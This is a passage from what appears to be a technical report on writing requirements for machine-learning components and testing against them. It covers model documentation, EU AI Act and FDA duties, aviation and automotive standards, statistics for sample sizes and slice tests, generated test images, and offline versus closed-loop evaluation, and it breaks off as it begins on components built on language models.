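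Five experts at adesso SE reviewed the first version of the template. Two would have recommended it to colleagues, two were neutral and one was critical. The critic wanted to remove the field for the user's role, and also the field for the benefit because the reason for the priority already covered it. The researchers removed both. They then tried the revised template on three projects at a second company, Serapion, by filling in a real requirement with each project's manager. The managers and developers found it useful for communication and for setting priorities, but not during a proof of concept, when a team is still finding out whether an idea works.

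The paper concludes that the template makes requirements more complete, but the researchers did not count how many requirements or details people recorded with and without it. The evaluation shows only that a few practitioners liked the template, and the feedback on MLTE is similarly limited.

### Keeping the records filled in and current

Busy people may leave any of these forms blank or stop updating them, and there is some evidence for this. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff cite studies that found documentation of models and datasets to be inconsistent and incomplete, with no clear purpose and no incentive to write it. MLTE's software accepts a blank card because every field is empty by default. Completing the card can also be a lot of work, since it has six entries for every column in a dataset, or 240 for a table with 40 columns.

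A program can fill in many of those entries. Each time the team trains a new version, it can read the columns, count the labels and measure how much memory the model uses. MLTE already generates its report from the card and the test results. Automation also makes it easier to follow Pomales (2025), who recommends that teams update their evaluation, model and data cards during development and treat them as part of the test evidence. But a program can measure only what exists, so it can find that the component uses 6 GB of memory but not that the plant can spare only 5 GB. A card generated entirely from code would therefore have the same gap as a model card.

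Linking requirement IDs to tests also makes some omissions easy to find. A short script can list every requirement without a test, every test without a requirement and every result from an old version of the model. The team can then refuse to release the component until the list is empty. However, a linked requirement and test can still disagree. In MLTE, the threshold appears as text on the card and again as a number in the test code. If the plant tightens R2 to 0.2% on the card and nobody edits the test, a model that misses the new threshold can still pass. Storing the number once and having both the card and the test read it would be safer.

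Teams can also write less. MLTE's guide allows them to leave parts of the card for later, and the adesso SE template became shorter after its first review. An evaluator gets more use from one page giving the source, assumptions, test and result for the five requirements that could stop a release than from 240 column descriptions. The rest can wait until the team decides to keep the prototype. Teams have less choice for some products because regulations require particular files, which the next section describes.

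The studies of MLTE and the template did not test whether any of these measures keeps documents current. The measures seem least likely to work for environment assumptions, since a script that reads the card and the code cannot detect that the plant has stopped spreading its waste in a single layer. Each assumption therefore needs a named person who can check it and a date for the next check. Before testing, the evaluator can ask that person whether the assumption still holds. If the person has left the company or does not know, the evaluator should list the assumption in the report as unconfirmed.

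## What regulators and standards ask to be written down

A team that uses MLTE can leave half the card blank. A company that sells a medical device or an aircraft has less choice, because regulators specify what its file must contain. They mostly regulate how the developer chooses an accuracy figure, records it and tests against it, and rarely set the figure themselves.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's documentation duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and safety components of products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) rather than the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

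None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without the new paperwork until it changes the design significantly.

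These duties mostly don't apply to cars and aircraft because they have their own safety laws, which are due to incorporate the Act's requirements. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. A battery detector like the recycling plant's could well count as a safety component because it is meant to prevent fires, but any duties would come through the machinery rules.

The table sets out where the Act covers what an evaluator needs.

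| What the evaluator needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose and assumptions | Intended purpose; main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them |
| Conditions | Hardware, input specifications where appropriate, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy |
| Metric | The metrics used, and why they suit this system |
| Threshold | Chosen before testing |
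| Test | Procedures, main characteristics of the test data, logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
| Result | Expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people |
| Changes | Changes made during the system's life, and any that the provider planned in advance |

Most of these items come from *Annex IV* of the Act (European Commission online edition), which lists the contents of the technical file. *Article 11* requires the provider to complete the file before selling the system and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies (the independent organisations that check products under EU law) must accept.

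Deployers receive a shorter document, the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires it to state the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with anything foreseeable that might change that accuracy. For an eye-screening system like the one in the Thai clinics, that should include poor lighting, so that a clinic could find out before buying the system that its room was too dark.

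*Article 15* of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which depends on the intended purpose and the state of the art, according to *Recital 74* as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Article 9* is more useful to an evaluator because it requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. None of these provisions gives a figure for accuracy, so the provider chooses the threshold, but must do so before the test.

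Annex IV weakens this rule a little. It requires providers to justify their metrics but does not mention thresholds, so a provider could explain why it measured recall without explaining why 90% was enough. The reason for the threshold ought to appear in the file's description of risk management, because Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", though it does not specify who makes that judgement.

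The duties apply to the AI system as sold, not to the trained model inside it. If another company supplies the model, the amended Article 25 requires that company and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The written agreement would be a good place to record requirements derived from the system, such as a response time or a minimum recall for each group, though the Act does not require this.

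### Who checks the file

Under *Article 43*, the provider checks its own compliance for most uses in Annex III, including hiring. This procedure, called internal control, doesn't involve a notified body. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. For medical devices and similar products, any notified body that assesses the product under existing law also assesses it against the AI Act.

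A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could define "appropriate" accuracy, but none does yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard was available. That standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, meaning the provider's procedures for developing and maintaining its systems. A provider could have excellent procedures and still choose an accuracy threshold that is too low.

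Work on accuracy has barely begun. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on accuracy. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to specify how many cases an eye-screening system may miss. A draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is further along and went out to national standards bodies for comment in May.

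### Planning changes in advance in the United States

A model's manufacturer usually wants to retrain it after release, which raises the question of whether a regulator has to approve every new version. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed manufacturers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application.

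The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets acceptance criteria for each change. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan may need to submit a new application.

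One invented example is a plan for an eye-screening device whose authorised model finds 90% of diseased eyes in photographs from camera A. The maker expects clinics to start buying camera B.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the model to accept photographs from camera B as well; same patients, same purpose, same output |
| Data | New patients from at least five clinics, photographed with both cameras; nobody in the test set appears in the training data |
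| Criterion 1 | Finds at least 87% of diseased eyes with camera B |
| Criterion 2 | With camera A, finds at most 1 percentage point fewer than the originally authorised model |
| Criterion 3 | Clears at least 85% of healthy eyes with either camera |
| Criterion 4 | Rejects at most 5% of photographs as ungradable with either camera |
| Release | Tell clinics what changed, and keep the old version ready in case of problems |
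| Main risk | Clinics that keep camera A get a worse model; criterion 2 limits this |

Suppose the test set contains 300 diseased eyes. With camera B, the retrained model finds 273 of them, or 91%, and it also meets the third and fourth criteria. With camera A, the authorised model finds 270 and the retrained one finds 265. That is a drop of 1.7 percentage points, so the change fails and the maker cannot release it under the plan.

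The maker may object, correctly, that five eyes could easily be due to chance, but it should have dealt with that in the plan by requiring a larger test set. The maker can now retrain the model and test it again, preferably on new patients, or submit a new application. Without a plan, it could have pointed to the good result for camera B and called the loss on camera A insignificant.

The fourth criterion stops the model from meeting the others by rejecting difficult photographs, which would send patients on the second trip that caused so much trouble in Thailand. The words "originally authorised" in the second criterion prevent small losses from adding up. If the plan compared each version with the one before, five updates could each lose 1 point and still pass, and the device would end up finding 85% of diseased eyes instead of 90%.

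Similarly, the AI Act normally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Article 43 applies this exemption to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, so it is unclear whether a model that the provider retrains once a year qualifies. The technical file must include test reports for planned changes, but the Act, unlike the FDA's guidance, does not explicitly require an acceptance criterion for each change.

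### Aviation, road vehicles and defence

Aviation comes closest to the derivation described earlier, from a hazard to a requirement on the component. For large passenger aircraft, the authorities already set a whole-system limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure. Engineers usually work with a figure of one in a billion per flight hour. The applicant then derives what each part must achieve.

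The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends this to learned components in a concept paper with guidance on "learning assurance". The applicant writes requirements for the component, including its operational design domain, derives data requirements from them, and shows that the data and the trained model meet these requirements. EASA also separates verifying the trained model from verifying the version installed on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a model can change its outputs. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, turns the same approach into an industry process. Neither document is law, but an authority can accept a standard like ED-324/ARP6983 as a way to show compliance.

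It is still hard to derive a figure for the model from a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. An aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so nobody can test a component against that limit directly. Applicants have to rely on safeguards outside the model and on assumptions about how often the model and the safeguards fail together.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, and to the standard on hazards that arise without any fault. It mainly adds requirements, safety analysis and verification for the dataset itself. It also calls for an assurance argument like the one SMIRK's developers published. The specification is voluntary and lets the manufacturer set the figures.

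US defence guidance adds testers who do not work for the developer. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which military users try the whole system in realistic conditions. The buyer usually sets the performance the system must reach. Operational testing can expose a false assumption about the environment that a test of the component alone would miss, but it happens late, when changing the model is expensive.

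### Could an outsider rerun the test?

| Regime | Level of the requirements | Who checks | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI system as sold | The provider for most uses in Annex III; a notified body for many products | The provider |
| FDA change control plan | The device, with criteria for each change to the model | The FDA | The maker proposes it and the FDA accepts or refuses |
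| EASA guidance, ED-324/ARP6983 | The aircraft, then the component | The aviation authority | The authority for the aircraft; the applicant for the component |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The vehicle, then the component and its data | Assessors whom the manufacturer chooses, or its customers | The manufacturer |
| US defence guidance | Mostly the whole system in use | Government testers | The buyer |

None of these regimes requires enough documentation to guarantee that an evaluator could rerun the test. To repeat it exactly, the evaluator would need the test data, the scoring code and the same version of the model. Annex IV requires a description of the test data, along with logs and reports, but not the data or the code. With the file for the eye-screening device, an evaluator could recalculate the rate from 265 out of 300 and notice if all the clinics were in one city, but could not check whether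 the model really detected 265.

Under *Annex VII*, a notified body also gets full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It can tell the provider to run further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable means has proved insufficient. These powers do not apply to a hiring system, because no notified body examines one.

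The FDA can also ask for more evidence, but it normally reviews the maker's results without repeating the tests, and the public sees only a summary. Aviation authorities can go beyond reading the file and inspect an applicant's records. In defence, the government can rerun the tests only if the contract gives it the data and a working copy of the model. Government testers can then start from the contractor's own tests, as Lewis proposed for MLTE.

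An exact rerun can expose a mistake or a false report, but it repeats any flaw in the test data. A fresh test on new patients gives better evidence of whether the device meets its requirement. To run one, the evaluator needs the finished product and a precise account of the population, the labels, the metric and the pass condition. The AI Act's file could supply most of this if the provider wrote it carefully, which makes its lack of an entry for thresholds more regrettable.

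### Who should set the threshold

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave thresholds to developers. The AI Act covers systems as different as hiring software and eye screening, and a single figure would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Even for one task, the right figure depends on the context, as it did in Berry's example of the stop signs. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need a judgement in context rather than a yes or no. A figure in a law would also go out of date quickly. If the best models come to miss 1% of cases, a legal limit of 10% would protect hardly anyone, and some makers would treat it as a target.

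The main objection is that the developer does not bear most of the harm. In an invented hiring example, interviewing an unsuitable applicant costs the employer €200, while rejecting a suitable one costs it €100 because plenty of others have applied. By Elkan's rule, the employer should interview only people whose chance of being suitable is above 200 / (200 + 100), or 67%. Counting the rejected applicant's own loss of, say, €500 lowers the threshold to 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%. The provider sells to employers, so it has a strong incentive to use the first calculation.

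Developers can also change a threshold after seeing the results. SMIRK's requirement set a threshold of 1% but its test report used 3%, and outsiders can see this only because the team published both documents. Article 9 forbids choosing the threshold afterwards but does not require the provider to file it with anyone before the test. Under internal control, nobody outside the company would know when it chose the threshold.

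Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards specify the process and the form of the evidence, while separate profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. This seems better than either extreme, since people who know eye screening could agree on a tolerable miss rate for it without having to consider hiring. A regulator can also set the tolerable harm and require the developer to derive the component's threshold and justify the derivation, as happens in aviation.

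Sector profiles would take years to write, judging by the delays so far, and would leave the decision to standards committees. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how such standards are developed. Until the profiles exist, an easier safeguard would be to make providers record each threshold, with its date and reason, before testing and publish it with the result. Rejected applicants could then at least see whose losses the provider had considered.

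## Testing a model against its requirements

Suppose the makers of the emergency brake have recorded, before the test, that the detector must report a pedestrian within 13 frames in at least 99.2% of approaches, and why they set that threshold. The evaluator still has to choose which approaches to test, how many to test and how many failures to accept.

### From requirement to verdict

The table follows this requirement through a test, with illustrative figures.

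| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Choose the data | 2,000 approaches within the operating conditions, each with a different pedestrian, on streets that the developers did not use for training or for adjusting the detector |
| Run the component | The version intended for release, on the car's own computer, at 10 frames a second |
| Measure | An approach is a failure if no report comes within 13 frames of the pedestrian becoming visible |
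| Decide | Pass if at most 9 approaches fail |
| Record | 7 failures, so a pass; the versions of the component, data and scoring code; the date of the pass rule; anything that did not go to plan |

The requirement allows failures in 0.8% of approaches, or 16 in 2,000. But a detector whose true failure rate is just over 0.8% would have 16 or fewer failures in more than half of tests of that size, so a limit of 16 would let many inadequate detectors pass. It would have 9 or fewer failures in only about 4% of tests. With 7 failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the detector succeeds in at least 99.3% of approaches.

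This calculation assumes that the approaches are independent. Counting every frame as a separate case would give 26,000 cases, but most would add little information because misses in successive frames are correlated. The same problem arises if the team films 100 volunteers 20 times each. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 approaches are equivalent to only about 190 independent ones. Even with no failures, the team could conclude only that the success rate is at least 98.4%.

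The training and test data also have to resemble the data the component will receive in use. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, advise an independent assessment team to compare these data with a sample from where the system will operate. They also recommend testing in an environment as close as possible to the real system.

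### How many cases a test needs

The smallest test is one that allows no failures. If a component's true success rate is R, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, the evaluator chooses n so that a component at the required rate would get through by luck at most 5% of the time:

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

Quality Digest calls this the success run theorem. For a required rate of 90%, it gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 cases. Quality Digest (2017) also describes a shortcut called the rule of three: after n cases without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

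| Required success rate | Cases needed, with no failures | By the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 30 |
| 99% | 299 | 300 |
| 99.2% | 373 | 375 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

The required rate and the confidence are easy to mix up. In the summary of *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide for statisticians, Collins (2010) writes that 29 cases with no failures, or 46 with one, show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. Those are the numbers for 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 cases with no failures, or 77 with one.

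If there are failures, the evaluator can calculate a lower bound on the true success rate. In the exact method, which Collins sets out, the bound is the rate at which a result at least this good would occur 5% of the time. For k successes in n cases, that rate is the 5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. With 90 successes in 100 cases, the parameters are 90 and 11, and the bound is 83.6%. A component that is right only 83.6% of the time would still get 90 or more out of 100 in one test in twenty, so 90 out of 100 doesn't establish a rate of 90%. The evaluator needs 96 successes to establish that rate, because 95 give a bound of 89.8%.

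A small test that is strict enough to reject bad components will also reject many good ones. Each of the following tests can show with 95% confidence that a component's rate is at least 90%, but they differ in how often they pass a component whose true rate is 95%.

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance that a component with a true rate of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
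| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% |

For the botanical garden's flower identifier, a test with 29 photographs would be enough in principle, but a good model would probably fail it, and its developers wouldn't know why. With 200 photographs, the model can get up to 12 wrong and still pass. The score of 183 out of 200 mentioned earlier means 17 wrong, so it isn't enough. It doesn't show that the model falls short either, because it is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 95%. The report should give the verdict as "not shown" and distinguish this from evidence that the component is bad.

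### Testing slices

A detector can do well on average and still miss a group of people, as happened with SMIRK's construction worker, so the evaluator also needs to test slices of the data. Slices are often small. If the data include only 20 wheelchair users and the detector reports all of them in time, the evaluator can show only that its success rate for them is at least 86%.

Evaluators often search for weak slices by comparing each one with the rest of the data and flagging any that is significantly worse. Suppose the component is equally good everywhere. If the evaluator tests 20 slices at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

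1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Testing each slice at the 0.25% level instead (5% divided by 20) brings the chance of a false alarm back below 5%, but it also makes real weaknesses harder to detect. If new data are available, it is better to treat a flagged slice as a possible weakness and test it again on cases that were not used to flag it.

When each slice has its own minimum, as each section of the garden does, no correction for the number of tests is needed to keep bad models out. A model that is below 90% in one section has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, however many sections there are, because it has to pass in that section too. But good models will often fail. In a test of 200 photographs per section, a model that is right 95% of the time has an 80% chance of passing in any one section, so its chance of passing in all of 20 sections is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

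To raise that to roughly 90%, the evaluator would need about 450 photographs per section, or 9,000 in total, which few gardens would pay for. The team could instead set minimums only for the slices that matter most, or accept lower confidence in each section and say so in the report.

### Showing that blur makes little difference

The garden's blur requirement needs a different calculation because it compares two rates. Brower-Sinning and colleagues pass the model if a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard test for a difference between two groups, finds no significant difference between its results on sharp and blurred photographs. But the test can miss a real difference if it uses too few photographs.

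Suppose the model names 92 of 100 sharp photographs correctly and 85 of 100 blurred ones. The test gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is above 0.05, so the model passes, even though the data are compatible with a drop of up to 14 percentage points. With 10,000 photographs of each kind and scores of 92% and 91%, the p-value is about 0.01 and the model fails, although few visitors would notice a drop of one point. Under this rule, developers can improve their chances of passing by testing on fewer photographs.

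To show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, medical researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept. The garden's staff could set one by considering how a drop in accuracy would affect a visitor. If accuracy fell by 3 points, a visitor who photographs 20 flowers would get 0.6 more wrong names on average. If that is the most the staff will accept, the margin is 3 points, and the model passes if the evaluator can show with 95% confidence that the drop is smaller.

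The blurred photographs are copies of the sharp ones, so the evaluator should compare them in pairs. The rank-sum test ignores the pairs and treats the two sets as unrelated. Let b be the number of photographs that the model names correctly only when they are sharp, c the number that it names correctly only when they are blurred, and n the number of pairs. The observed drop d and its standard error SE are

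d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The upper limit on the drop is d + 1.645 × SE. For example, with 1,000 pairs, b = 30 and c = 20, the drop is 1 point and the upper limit is about 2.2 points, so the model passes. If the evaluator treated the same results as two unrelated sets with scores of 92% and 91%, the upper limit would be 3.05 points and the model would narrowly fail.

### Generating test images from requirements

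Filming thousands of approaches is expensive, and some of the situations a requirement covers are rare. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead generates test images from the text of the requirement. It works with requirements of the form "if [precondition], then the component shall [postcondition]". One example, based on Virginia's traffic law, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the component shall not accelerate.

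The method has four steps:

1. Software labels the training images with terms from a glossary, such as "in the same lane". For driving scenes, it reads the terms from a map of the objects and their positions. For photographs of faces and animals, it puts yes-or-no questions to a model that interprets images.
2. The researchers select the images that satisfy the precondition and use them to fine-tune Flux, a public image generator. They train a separate version for each requirement, which takes about an hour and a half for the driving scenes.
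3. They give the precondition to the fine-tuned generator as a prompt, and it produces new images.
4. The component processes each image, and a program checks the output against the postcondition. In the example, the acceleration must be zero or less.

The fine-tuning matters because the original generator produced driving scenes with the wrong camera angle or with cars on the wrong side of the road. The researchers tried the method on 23 requirements over four datasets, usually with ten batches of 1,000 images per requirement.

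| Dataset | Requirements | Example | Share of images on which the component passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | A very thick 3 is still a 3 | About 97% for five requirements, lower for one |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 6 | A person with glasses and a hat has glasses | Below 90% for two or four requirements, depending on who labelled the training images |
| SGSM (simulated driving) | 7 | No acceleration towards a vehicle within 10 metres | At least 99.7% for four requirements, much lower for three |
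| ImageNet (animals) | 4 | An animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs is some kind of bird | 93.7% to 99.5%, across three models |

The main risk is that a generated image does not satisfy its precondition, in which case the component's output on it cannot be used to test the requirement. Classifiers that the researchers trained to check this accepted an average of 91.9% of the images in the first three datasets, but only 82.3% of the driving scenes. The classifiers make mistakes, and the researchers' own inspection suggests that some of the rejected images did satisfy their preconditions.

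Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%, calculated as a share of all the tests. The share of failures that are false alarms can be far higher, and a developer who has to investigate the failures will want to know that figure. For example, one requirement was that the car shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11% of the tests failed, and the researchers inspected 30 of the failures. All 30 images showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the component had been right not to accelerate.

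The researchers then retrained the generator without images of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, and only one test in 1,000 failed. The change removed the false alarms, but it probably also removed most of the tests in which the car should accelerate while another vehicle is a safe distance ahead, a situation the requirement still covers.

Passes can be wrong too, but the researchers inspected only failures in this way. For one lane-keeping requirement, the classifiers accepted 65% of the images. If the classifiers were right, about a third of the passes would be irrelevant to the requirement.

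Realistic-looking images are not necessarily good tests. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) found that standard image-similarity scores did not track the measures it uses to judge synthetic driving scenes.

The method also cannot show that a detector meets a limit such as 99.2%, because the generator does not produce situations in the proportions in which they occur on the road. The generator learns from the same kind of data as the component, so it is unlikely to add wheelchair users if the data contain none. The method seems most useful for finding faults, which the evaluator can then investigate with real images.

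### What a pass leaves open

Two components can pass the same test and behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Models in the same set had almost the same scores on ordinary test data, but their results diverged under conditions that the data did not cover, such as photographs of eyes taken with an unfamiliar type of camera. A pass for one version is therefore limited evidence about the next version, even if the developers train it in the same way.

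A good score on the component's own test may also be a poor guide to what the whole system does. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and closed-loop tests of three networks that steer a car. The offline test measured the average steering-angle error on recorded images. In the closed-loop test, each network drove a simulated car, so its errors affected the images it saw next. The two tests gave conflicting results in 46%, 63% and 60% of 90 scenarios for the three networks respectively. By the published counts, the cars strayed too far from the centre of the lane in 224 of the 270 drives, and the offline test caught only 74 of these. The researchers attribute the missed failures to small errors that accumulate until the car leaves its lane.

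Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated an earlier version of this study and found high agreement between offline and closed-loop results. They measured the offline error just before each failure instead of averaging it over the whole drive, and matched the images more carefully. Their result suggests that averaging had hidden the errors that mattered. However, an evaluator has to run the closed-loop test to locate the failures, so the result does not show that offline testing could have replaced it.

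The evidence that offline scores predict driving performance is more encouraging for object detectors, whose errors pass through other software before affecting the car, than for steering networks, which control it directly. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car. Average precision, the usual score for detectors, had a correlation of 0.81 with the overall driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions (ignoring the sign). Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation with collisions to 0.96. The offline scores took about four minutes to calculate, and the driving test took three days per detector.

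These correlations are high enough to make offline scores useful for comparing detectors. But half of the 16 detectors were versions the researchers saved halfway through training, which probably widened the differences in quality and made the correlation easier to find. All 16 also worked with the same planner, the software that chooses the car's path, and another planner might be sensitive to different errors. An evaluator can't tell from a strong correlation across detectors which score is safe enough.

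*Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) more recently reached a similar conclusion, with a similar reservation. It tested models that answer questions about what a car's cameras show. Models with better answers generally drove more safely in simulation, but the researchers left out one model as an outlier. A component score would mislead an evaluator about such a model, because its training had made it better at predicting how to drive and worse at answering general questions.

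*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that scores can mislead because they usually treat all errors equally. *EPSM* (2025) constructs a scene in which a detector misses a car approaching a junction from the left, and the car using the detector collides with it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles.

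How well an offline test predicts a planner's performance in simulated driving depends on the score used. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant correlation between results in simulated driving and the distance between the planned path and a human driver's. A score that also covers collisions and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those results across eight planners. Even so, the planner with the best collision score came fifth in simulated driving, partly because the simulator penalises slow cars. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one planner and found that versions with better offline collision scores tended to do worse in simulation. The paper suggests this happened because the other cars in the offline test followed recorded paths and could not react.

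The closed-loop result is not fully reliable, though. Both of these comparisons used the Bench2Drive benchmark, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's controller can override the model and steer towards the next point on the route by itself. A planner may therefore get credit for steering it did not do.

Collisions may also be too rare for comparing components. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), the car had 2 preventable collisions in 465 simulated drives with the proposed perception method and between 5 and 8 with the alternatives, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also reports how often the car failed to brake when it should have and how often it braked hard without need. These errors correspond to the two hazards of an emergency brake and happen often enough to reveal differences. An evaluator could count them to check whether a detector that passes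 its own test also makes the car brake properly.

### When a component fails

A failed test can mean that the component, the requirement or the test itself is faulty. The easiest first step is to look at the failures. The RBT4DNN study contains an example of each kind of failure.

| What the failures show | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle is within 10 metres, although the precondition rules this out | The test | Correct the images and test again |
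| The car does not slow down for a red light that is still far away | The requirement | Ask the system's owner what the car should do |
| One of three models calls six-legged insects "ticks", which have eight legs | The model | Retrain it, or add a safeguard |

Running the failing cases on other models or showing them to people also helps locate the problem. Of the 932 failures that Mozumder and colleagues examined on ImageNet, about 36% were common to all three models. In one such image, a moth sat on a daisy and the models answered "daisy", which is a reasonable answer. When only one model fails, the problem is more likely to lie in that model. This is only a clue, because models trained on the same data can share a real weakness.

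An evaluator who corrects wrong labels among a model's failures should also check a random sample of its passes, preferably without knowing which cases passed, because correcting only the failures can inflate the score. Suppose a model matches the labels for 880 of 1,000 photographs, and a check of the 120 failures shows that the label was wrong and the model right in 30 of them. Correcting those labels raises the score to 91%, which is above the 90% threshold. But if the model repeated the labeller's mistake in 20 of the 880 passes, the true score is 89%.

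Changing a requirement after a failure needs even more care. For the distant red light, Mozumder and colleagues suggest a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 m. That would probably remove most of the failures. But by the braking figures used earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs 31 m to stop on a wet road, so under the revised requirement it could start braking too late to stop at the light. Whoever changes the requirement should derive the new limit from the hazard again, not from the distance at which the model starts to pass.

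### What to rerun after a change

When programmers change one function in ordinary software, they can often limit retesting to the parts that depend on it. Retraining a model can change its output on any input, so the evaluator cannot safely tell which requirements are unaffected. Changes that don't involve retraining need less work.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Every test of its outputs, including slices and robustness; a quick check of time and memory; the closed-loop tests |
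| New alarm threshold, same model | Misses and false alarms, which the evaluator can recalculate from stored scores; then the closed-loop tests |
| New camera or new code that prepares the inputs | Everything, with new data from the changed source |
| New computer or converted model | Time and memory; a comparison of outputs on the same inputs; every test of the outputs if they differ by more than an agreed tolerance |
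| New requirement or environment assumption | Possibly nothing, if stored results already answer the question |

Evidence records like MLTE's are most useful for the last row. If the recycling plant speeds up its belt and the battery detector has 0.35 seconds per item instead of 0.5, the evaluator can look up how long each item took in the last test.

A retrained model can also do better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled. For instance, an old detector might fail in 7 of 2,000 approaches and its replacement in 5, including 4 that the old one handled. The evaluator should run both versions on the same approaches and look at each new failure individually, since all 4 might involve children. The paired calculation from the blur example can then show whether the new version is worse by more than an agreed margin.

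Repeated testing also uses up the test data. If developers train the detector on the approaches it failed, its next score on those approaches shows only that it has learned them. Developers can keep these cases to check that old faults have not returned, but the evaluator needs new cases to estimate the success rate.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass by luck, even if each attempt is tested on fresh data. Suppose a team submits five versions, none of them quite good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The report on the version that passed should also list the failed attempts. If there were many, the evaluator can ask for the version to pass a second test on new data before release.

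## Requirements for components built on language models

The recycling plant's developers trained their own battery detector, so they could retrain it after it failed a test. An online shop that wants an assistant to answer customers' messages will more likely rent a large language model, a general-purpose model that generates text, from a company such as OpenAI. The shop's developers steer the model with a prompt, a set of written instructions that their software sends with each customer's message. They did not train the model and cannot see its training data. If the provider replaces the model with a new version, the assistant may behave differently even though the shop has changed nothing.

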